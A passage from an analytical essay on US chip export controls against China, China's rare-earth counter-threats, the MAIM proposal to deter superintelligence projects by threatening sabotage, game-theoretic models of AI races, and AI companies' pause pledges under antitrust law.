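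This will be difficult to enforce because a data centre may serve a Chinese company through an intermediary. The legal position is also confusing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older official guidance that the controls did not apply to computing services. But the Bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already banned such services, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

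A study described in The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed sales of these chips to China. Such patterns may identify the hardware but can't show whether a developer smuggled it or rented it legally in Malaysia.

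China's own chip production is harder to measure. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's founder conceded that its best chip was a generation behind American chips.

China's government became a bigger obstacle to Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip than the US government, a result the controls were not designed to produce. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The buyers had pulled back after guidance from their own government. In November some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet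 companies had received only about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia then ended its licensed shipments without saying why.

### What the gap between models can tell

Another way to judge the controls is by how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Both estimates are about a year old, and they measure different things, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

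Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls. If the gap is seven months, the controls could have added six of those months or none. Chinese developers also differ from American ones in money, staff and methods, and they can train their models on the outputs of American models. A small gap might even reflect chips that Chinese developers obtained despite the controls, in which case better enforcement would widen it. The quality of a country's best model also doesn't show how many people the country has the chips to serve.

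### Whether to withhold

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies rent distant data centres and risk smuggling to get around them, which they would not do if Chinese chips were just as good. When Washington restricted renting in November 2026, the president of the internet company Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The controls may also cost the United States little. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* reports that the bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but that Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

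Opponents think the controls have created a Chinese chip industry that will make the controls useless. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) notes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing in a few years, which leaves that market to Huawei and others. American officials reportedly approved H200 sales to China partly to slow this shift. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

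Investors seem to have believed both sides. The day after the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

The argument for selling has weakened since Beijing turned away most of the H200s. If China is going to build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips, selling them gives it computing power now without keeping it dependent later. The controls very probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, but nobody has shown how much this slows their work on new models.

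### Reversals and credibility

Pure denial doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, since a rival can't train models on chips it doesn't receive. The United States also set no conditions that China could meet to have the 2022 controls lifted. But how hard China works on substitutes depends on what it believes about future sales, and in 2025 the United States stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within about three months. A Chinese planner would need to be very trusting to put the chance of another cut-off below the 15% in the example.

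Beijing had other reasons to refuse the H200, reportedly including a fear of hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Still, it behaved as one would expect of a buyer that doubts its supplier's reliability. By alternating between bans and sales, the United States gives China a motive to replace American chips and a chance to stockpile them while sales are allowed.

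A fixed rule, such as selling only chips that are two generations old, would be more predictable. Trump came close to suggesting one in November 2026, when he said that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But a remark in an interview isn't binding. Congress is considering bills that would let it review licences. That would make a ban harder to reverse and so more believable, just as Congress's control over loans did for the threat to South Korea.

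The Bureau also said the November rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission that the government was divided. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of China's reaction was restraining American policy.

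### China's counter-threat

China can also withhold supplies. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In 2024 it produced 99% of the world's gallium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and in April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths.

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced that foreign products would need its permission if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a Chinese spokesman presented this requirement partly as a response to the American rule. Trump threatened tariffs of 100%, but on 30 October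 he met Xi Jinping and each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year. Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year* (2025) describes the suspensions as an exchange.

China's threat had worked within three weeks. It also changed the purpose of the American controls, because a restriction that Washington will trade for minerals no longer looks like a national security measure. The two governments tacitly agreed that the United States would add no technology restrictions and China would keep exporting the minerals. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

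The American rule of November 2026 tested that bargain. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a week later the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium ban, though only until 27 January 2027. In Selten's terms, the threat was hard to carry out once it had failed, because cutting off minerals would not have given Chinese companies their rented chips back and might have brought more American controls. The short extension lets China make the threat again in the next round of talks.

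China's threat, like the American one, will lose force as the other side finds substitutes. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That is probably optimistic, since a year earlier Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) had judged that Western projects for gallium and similar materials were years away from meaningful output. But if China's leaders believed him, they would have reason to use the threat soon, as Japan had reason to fight while it still had oil.

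## Threats to sabotage a rival state's AI project

Export controls can slow a rival's AI project, but they don't stop it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that governments would go further and threaten to sabotage such projects. They called the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a regime in which the threat of sabotage deters each state from bidding for AI dominance.

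The bids in question are for *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Many of the responses are instead about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks.

### What the proposal claims

Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that it could dominate every rival, even one with nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully (the problem that Patell and Guest try to solve), so they would see the project as a threat to their existence. They could also sabotage it, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres and a fragile supply chain, and security at most laboratories is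 lax.

Here, the rising actor is the state with the threatening AI project, and the established actor is any state that wants to stop it, even if that state is the weaker of the two. The United States and China could each be both at once. In the basic game, the established actor needed a commitment device because it would lose 12 by attacking but only 8 by accepting the build-up. If it would lose 100 by accepting, it would prefer to attack and would not need a commitment device. MAIM is appealing because its threat seems to pass Selten's test without one.

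The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, sets out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) the steps a state would take if it detected a dangerous AI project in a rival state. They begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down.

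The name MAIM imitates *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Unlike MAD, which works by punishment, MAIM works mainly by denial, since the sabotage comes before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, although by Levy's distinction most such attacks would be preventive.

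The original paper presented MAIM both as a situation that already exists and as a policy to adopt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell which it was, and a defender of the proposal conceded below their article that the paper could have been clearer. MIRI asks why, if MAIM already exists, nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Covert sabotage might go unnoticed, but a threat that nobody has made cannot deter anyone.

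### Whether domination is at stake

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. AI may improve without a sudden jump, in which case no country would get far ahead. When they wrote, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. China might also steal a leading American model, and a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its arsenal to retaliate even against a state with superintelligence.

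Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could grow enormously once AI systems do all the research. If research became ten times faster, six months would produce as much progress as five years at the old pace. They quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have both written about such acceleration. A government can't safely assume that these executives are wrong, even though they have commercial reasons to be optimistic about their products.

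The threat is credible, though, only if the governments making it already believe in the danger. If domination would be a loss of 100 and an attack a loss of 12, a government should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 12%. A government that puts the chance at 5% will let the project continue, whatever it has threatened. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that many governments are in this position, because training a large model still seems normal and firing missiles at a data centre does not. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare such operations, and that norms will change as officials grasp the stakes.

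*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found a similar division in RAND exercises on a scenario with a race to AGI. Participants who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than the others, who had no reason to hurry. That response would have meant bypassing the American government's usual procedures.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do what the threat is meant to prevent without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see the rival cross it, and both states must know where it is. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

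MIRI thinks this line is hard to pinpoint and comes late. AI systems already help researchers, and each new model helps them a little more, so no single step clearly crosses it. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve it substantially after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. If it waited until the recursion was unmistakable, it might have very little time left to act. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that the recursion could take only days or weeks.

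Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws requiring "reasonable" conduct also work without precise definitions. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, a small attack would show the rival that it had gone too far.

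A build-up is a long series of steps, so it compares poorly with bringing down the power grid, which would be a single event that everybody noticed. A vague warning gives the state that issued it an excuse not to act at each step, as Snyder and Borghard found. Clear lines also have problems. Iran expanded its enrichment for years while staying just short of a line that its enemies had drawn at the weapon itself.

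MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things that outsiders can count, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2023, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An earlier line gives more warning but would delay useful AI, a drawback MIRI accepts. The United States and China have already built many large data centres, so a threat against those would have to compel rather than deter.

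### Judging a project from outside

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that rivals could watch each other's progress. It was published in AI Frontiers, a magazine whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks.

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but better methods matter too and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones.
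- Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival has understood them.
- At least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, some of them at several sites.
- Spying to check on a project looks the same as spying to steal from it.

A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack an imaginary one. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Large stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. In the earlier example of secret building, about 97% of attacks were mistakes once a missed build-up meant a loss of 200.

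Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections and checks on chip locations, since states would have little reason to accept these without pressure. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a working threat to get the inspections. MIRI sees only one alternative, which is to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and it expects states to resist that as blackmail.

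Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the problem does not come from MAIM, since Chinese laboratories would be no easier to watch without it. But their remedy faces the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing will also learn how to disable it. Under MAIM, that vulnerability is an advantage because it keeps every state's project in check, but a government that doubts its rival's restraint will not see it that way.

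### How long sabotage would delay a project

A state that loses a data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that future projects may spread across many sites or go underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's data centres are too large and too hot for that. MIRI expects the owners to notice most interference early, restore a saved version of the model and carry on. It also doubts that any one attack would reach most of the hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit.

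In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI admits that this is a small sample. Because players also make up the effects of their attacks, the exercises are better evidence of what people would try than of whether it would work.

The value of a delay depends on how far ahead the target is. If one country leads by six months, an attack that delays it by four months still leaves it two months ahead. A ten-month delay would put the attacker four months ahead, and the other country would then have reason to fear the attacker's project. Repeated sabotage by both sides could keep the two projects roughly level without stopping either.

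Delay is a weak deterrent too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by suffering an attack, since it loses the project either way. Suppose a finished project would be worth 100 and the state has already paid for it. Giving up and failing both bring it nothing, so it should continue even with a one in a hundred chance of success. The threat deters only if an attack would also do other harm. If the state expected a 90% chance of an attack that would end the project and destroy other assets worth 20, continuing would be worth 10 − 18 = −8, so it would stop. But the threat would then rely on punishment as well as denial, which MIRI considers far more dangerous.

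Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it protected its project and refused to talk, its rivals would know that it was hostile. These benefits are smaller than deterrence, and the last is doubtful, since a state may harden its data centres because it wants to dominate others or because others have threatened to attack them. Iran's tunnels are similarly consistent with a nuclear weapons programme and with a fear of being bombed.

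Data centres are vulnerable to physical attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

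The strikes show that a state much weaker than the United States can hit such buildings. They are not evidence that a threat to do so would deter an AI project, because Iran was retaliating for a bombing campaign. They also do not show how long an attack would delay training a leading model. The sites were in small states without nuclear weapons, and attacking one in China or the United States would be a very different decision.

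### The risk of nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney consider the risk of nuclear retaliation their most serious objection to the threat's credibility. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American AI project, and even more so before firing missiles at one. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

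Suppose again that domination would be a loss of 100 and that an attack itself causes a loss of 12. Now add a 5% chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from attacking rises to 62, so a government should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 62%. If the attack also has only an even chance of stopping the project, it is never worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected loss from domination by at most 50. But if the government thinks domination would be as bad as nuclear war, an attack that is sure to work is justified once the chance of domination exceeds 6.2%.

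Hendrycks and Khoja lean towards the last view because they treat a rival's monopoly as a threat to a state's existence. They also argue that a bid for complete dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Whichever description is fairer, escalation depends on how the target sees the attack, and a government that believes it is doing ordinary research is unlikely to see it as self-defence.

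They also reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project whoever would carry it out. This is true of denial in general. But Wildeford and Delaney's point is that the target may retaliate, and an unknown attacker makes retaliation less predictable because the target might blame the wrong country.

The target can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening data centres and hiding progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines and agreed steps. If China followed MAIM and the United States followed this alternative, a commitment race could leave China bound to attack an American project and the United States bound to retaliate, and neither would win.

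### Whether the threat invites an attack

Nuclear powers can wait because each can retaliate even after a first strike. A state that loses the race to superintelligence may not be able to. If the winner could disarm it, a threat to retaliate afterwards would not be credible, so the loser would have to act before the race ended, and the leading state can foresee this. AI Frontiers describes the resulting spiral, in which each side decides to strike first because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success.

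Hendrycks and Khoja consider escalation unavoidable, with or without MAIM, if states are rational and do not cooperate. They think MAIM adds steps and conversations that make an attack less sudden. That may help a state that sees a small early attack as a warning, but it won't help one that sees the attack as the start of a campaign to disarm it.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They built a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, applied it to AGI, and examined three ways in which that pressure might lead to war. They considered the political consequences if rapid technical progress continued, without judging whether it will. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks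 of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds the probability low.

Both versions also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-period example suggests a possible reason. A state that already has AGI can expect its chance of winning to fall once its rival catches up, whereas a state that is behind has to attack while it is weaker and while nobody knows what AGI will do. MAIM concentrates on attacks by the state that is behind. A state may also let its monopoly end without going to war, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

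Uncertainty can push leaders either way. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract that an Argentine defence faculty reposted, it may strengthen the pressure to act early, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date they don't know. The newsletter Import AI draws an uncomfortable conclusion from the RAND work. If leaders are likelier to attack when they believe in powerful AI, then explaining it to them better could make war more likely. (The newsletter doesn't take this as a decisive reason to keep them ignorant.)

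Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Ambiguity gives a state threatening sabotage a reason to wait for better evidence, but waiting is riskier when the race is close.

### What formal models add

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as each choosing whether to develop AGI as fast as possible or more cautiously. It finds that they could face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were cautious.

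*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models two countries whose options include sabotage. Cooperation would bring both countries the fastest growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal later. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

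A small example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it comes first nine times in ten. Racing therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.4 whatever the other does, which adds 0.4 × 80 = 32 to its average result. But each country that races also adds a probability *q* of a catastrophe that would lower both countries' results by 1,000.

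A self-interested country therefore races if 1,000*q* is less than 32, that is, if *q* is below 3.2%. At any *q* above zero, both countries would be better off if both held back, because when both race they share the added danger and neither gains an advantage, so below 3.2% they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *q* is above 3.2%, each would stop even if the other did not, and a moratorium would need no threats.

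| Value of coming second | Gain from racing | Each country races if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 32 | 3.2% |
| −100 | 80 | 8% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed gap between coming first and coming second. A country that expects the winner to dominate it will keep racing at five times the risk that would stop a country expecting a comfortable second place. The estimate of *q* matters just as much, and developers who trust their own safety measures will put it near zero.

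Threats of sabotage can support a moratorium in this game. If both countries have agreed to hold back and one secretly races, there is a probability *s* that the other notices and stops it in time, in which case the contest is even again and the cheat loses 10. With *s* at 3/4, cheating is worth ¼(32 − 1,000*q*) − 7.5 on average. This is positive only if *q* is below 0.2%, so the agreement survives in nearly all the cases where there was a dilemma. With *s* at 1/2, the threshold is 2.2% and the threat achieves much less. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence can lead to cooperation is sound in principle, but it depends on good detection, which is what their critics doubt most.

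A country that catches the other cheating can also race instead of attacking. If *q* is 1%, a race between them leaves each 20 worse off than mutual restraint. The country that caught the other will attack only if it would lose less than 20 by doing so, and a 5% chance of nuclear war alone would be a far greater loss. A country too far behind to race doesn't have that option. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as one that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

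When an AI catastrophe in one country would also harm others, each government has a reason to slow its own project, but also a reason to attack another country's. Shared danger therefore does not always make peace more likely. Root's cooperative result and MAIM both rest on this danger, but governments respond to it by restraining themselves in Root's result and by restraining others under MAIM.

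### Riding out the transition

If fear of coming second drives the race, a state can also try to make second place more bearable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce, instead of trying to win a race to AGI or hold others back. The idea comes from the Cold War, when forces able to survive a first strike made striking first less attractive. In the example, if the value of second place rises from −100 to 20, a country stops racing at a risk of 3.2% instead of 8%.

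*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise argues for restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience would make such threats less credible, because a state that could live with a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack. But nobody knows which weapons AGI would make possible, so a government can't be sure its defences would work. They might not help at all if the rival lost control of its system.

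Riding out the transition conflicts with MAIM, because it means protecting data centres, whereas under MAIM states would leave them vulnerable so that everyone's projects remain in check. A government that wanted both would have to harden its own data centres while asking its rival not to.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines what the United States should do if AGI were imminent or already existed. It does not predict either. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because whoever owned it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. It also argues that China may not be fully committed to the race, because AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

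CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. These phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI arrives, and a threat tied to its arrival would then have no clear trigger. CNAS's recommendations include tracking what AGI requires and how well leading systems perform, talking to China about AI, and, in case China gets AGI first, preparing to copy or steal the technology, which would end China's monopoly without destroying anything.

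It also recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. This part attracted press coverage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centres, and TechRadar went further with the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Both quote passages in which the report's author, Jacob Stokes, sets out the options of a state that has fallen behind. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls bombing the most dangerous option.

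Recommending an exercise is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. If American officials still need to work out when they would intervene, China cannot know what limits to stay within. Chinese planners who read the headlines may still decide to disperse and harden their data centres.

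## AI companies: building first and promising to pause

An AI company cannot lawfully sabotage a competitor's data centre, and an agreement between the two to build less may also be illegal. It can buy computing power early, refuse rivals access to its technology, press for rules that bind everyone, or promise to slow down under certain conditions.

A company that sells its model to the public has difficulty refusing rivals access, because they can train their own models on its answers, which is called *distillation*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude developer Anthropic, has backed measures against unauthorised distillation, mainly with China in mind. His support for such measures suggests that companies cannot stop it themselves.

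### Buying computing power first

A company that spends heavily on data centres may hope to deter others from following. In the price-war example, which resembles Dixit's model, extra capacity kept a competitor out only if the incumbent could not resell it. Computing power is easy to resell or rent out while other customers are waiting for the same chips, as they were in late 2026. A large stock of chips is therefore a weak commitment to fight. Buying early can still hurt a rival directly by leaving it fewer of the scarce chips.

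As with DuPont's expansion, demand alone might explain the spending. Suppose a data centre costs 10. If customers will pay 12 for its output, the company builds it whatever its rivals do. If customers will pay only 8, but deterring a rival is worth another 3 to the company, it builds the data centre for the deterrent effect. An outsider sees the same spending in both cases. The clearest sign of deterrence would be half-empty data centres, but the chip shortage in 2026 suggests there were few.

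The leaders' spending has not kept well-funded rivals out of the market, whatever its purpose. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already well ahead. xAI has since raised $20 billion in a single funding round for infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Investors would not have invested that much if they thought the leaders' data centres had shut out new entrants. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

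Poorer followers may have seen a $20 billion funding round and decided to build something else. If so, the leaders' spending deterred them, even if the leaders only wanted to serve their customers.

### A game of pausing

Companies that cannot stop rivals from building may still prefer that everyone builds more slowly. Suppose two companies lead the field, and each chooses between pausing to improve safety and racing ahead. The first number in each cell is company A's result.

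| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather both pause, for 4 each, than both race, for 2 each. But if B pauses, A gets 5 by racing instead of 4, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 0. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one RAND found between states. In 2023 an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none did, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

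Now suppose the companies agree to pause, and auditors catch any company that races alone, which lowers its payoff by 2. Racing alone then brings 3, less than the 4 from pausing together, so neither company has a reason to break the agreement. But if both race, there is no agreement to enforce. Each company gets 2 and would get 0 by pausing alone, so neither has a reason to stop. Both pausing and both racing are now stable, and the outcome depends on trust. A company does better by pausing only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

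The auditors do not need to catch every violation. A company that races alone gets 5, minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by that chance must be at least 1. A penalty of 2 is therefore enough if the chance of being caught is at least one half. If the only penalty is bad press worth 0.5, a company will break the agreement even when it is certain to be caught.

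A law can remove the need for companies to trust each other, which an agreement cannot. If the government imposes a fine of 3 on every company that races, racing alone brings 2 and racing together brings −1, so each company does better by pausing whatever the others do.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed.

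Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and other developers should pause work on similar models, until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but no company can count on the others. A formal agreement gives them that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend legally, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

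Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Suppose this risk lowers each company's payoff by 1.5 if they pause together, and a company that breaks the agreement escapes it. Each company then gets 2.5 from pausing together but 3 from racing alone, so the agreement fails even with good auditors.

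*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing antitrust exemptions only partly protect companies that agree to pause. It suggests that a court would be more lenient toward companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables. That is legally safer because every company remains free to race. Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring a pause, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

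### What companies have promised

Few of the promises that AI companies have made resemble the agreement in the game.

| Promise or pause | Trigger | Who can check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: help a careful rival instead of competing with it | The rival is close to building AGI | OpenAI judges for itself | None named |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026: pause training | Models outgrow the safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism |
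| Anthropic, since February 2026: delay under certain conditions | A clear lead, or rivals that contain the risks | Anthropic judges; outsiders review its procedures | Criticism |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026: admit evaluators | None; access is continuous | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026: pauses of their own | The company's own judgement | Mainly the company | None; it can resume at will |
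| White House accord, September 2026: controls and audits | None that requires a pause | Auditors working with each company | None in law |

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If rivals had believed this promise, a careful leader could have taken its time without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But the clause named no outside judge, so OpenAI would have assessed both the rival's values and its chances. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project.

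Anthropic's September 2023 policy came closer to a promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under this policy, the company would stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The pledge applied whatever rivals did, so in the game it committed Anthropic to accept a payoff of 0 if they raced.

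Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member wrote that the new policy avoided tying the company to the mast. Schelling advised people to bind themselves this way only when it would change what an opponent did. Anthropic's pledge gave its rivals no reason to pause, because in the game they do better by racing whether or not Anthropic keeps it.

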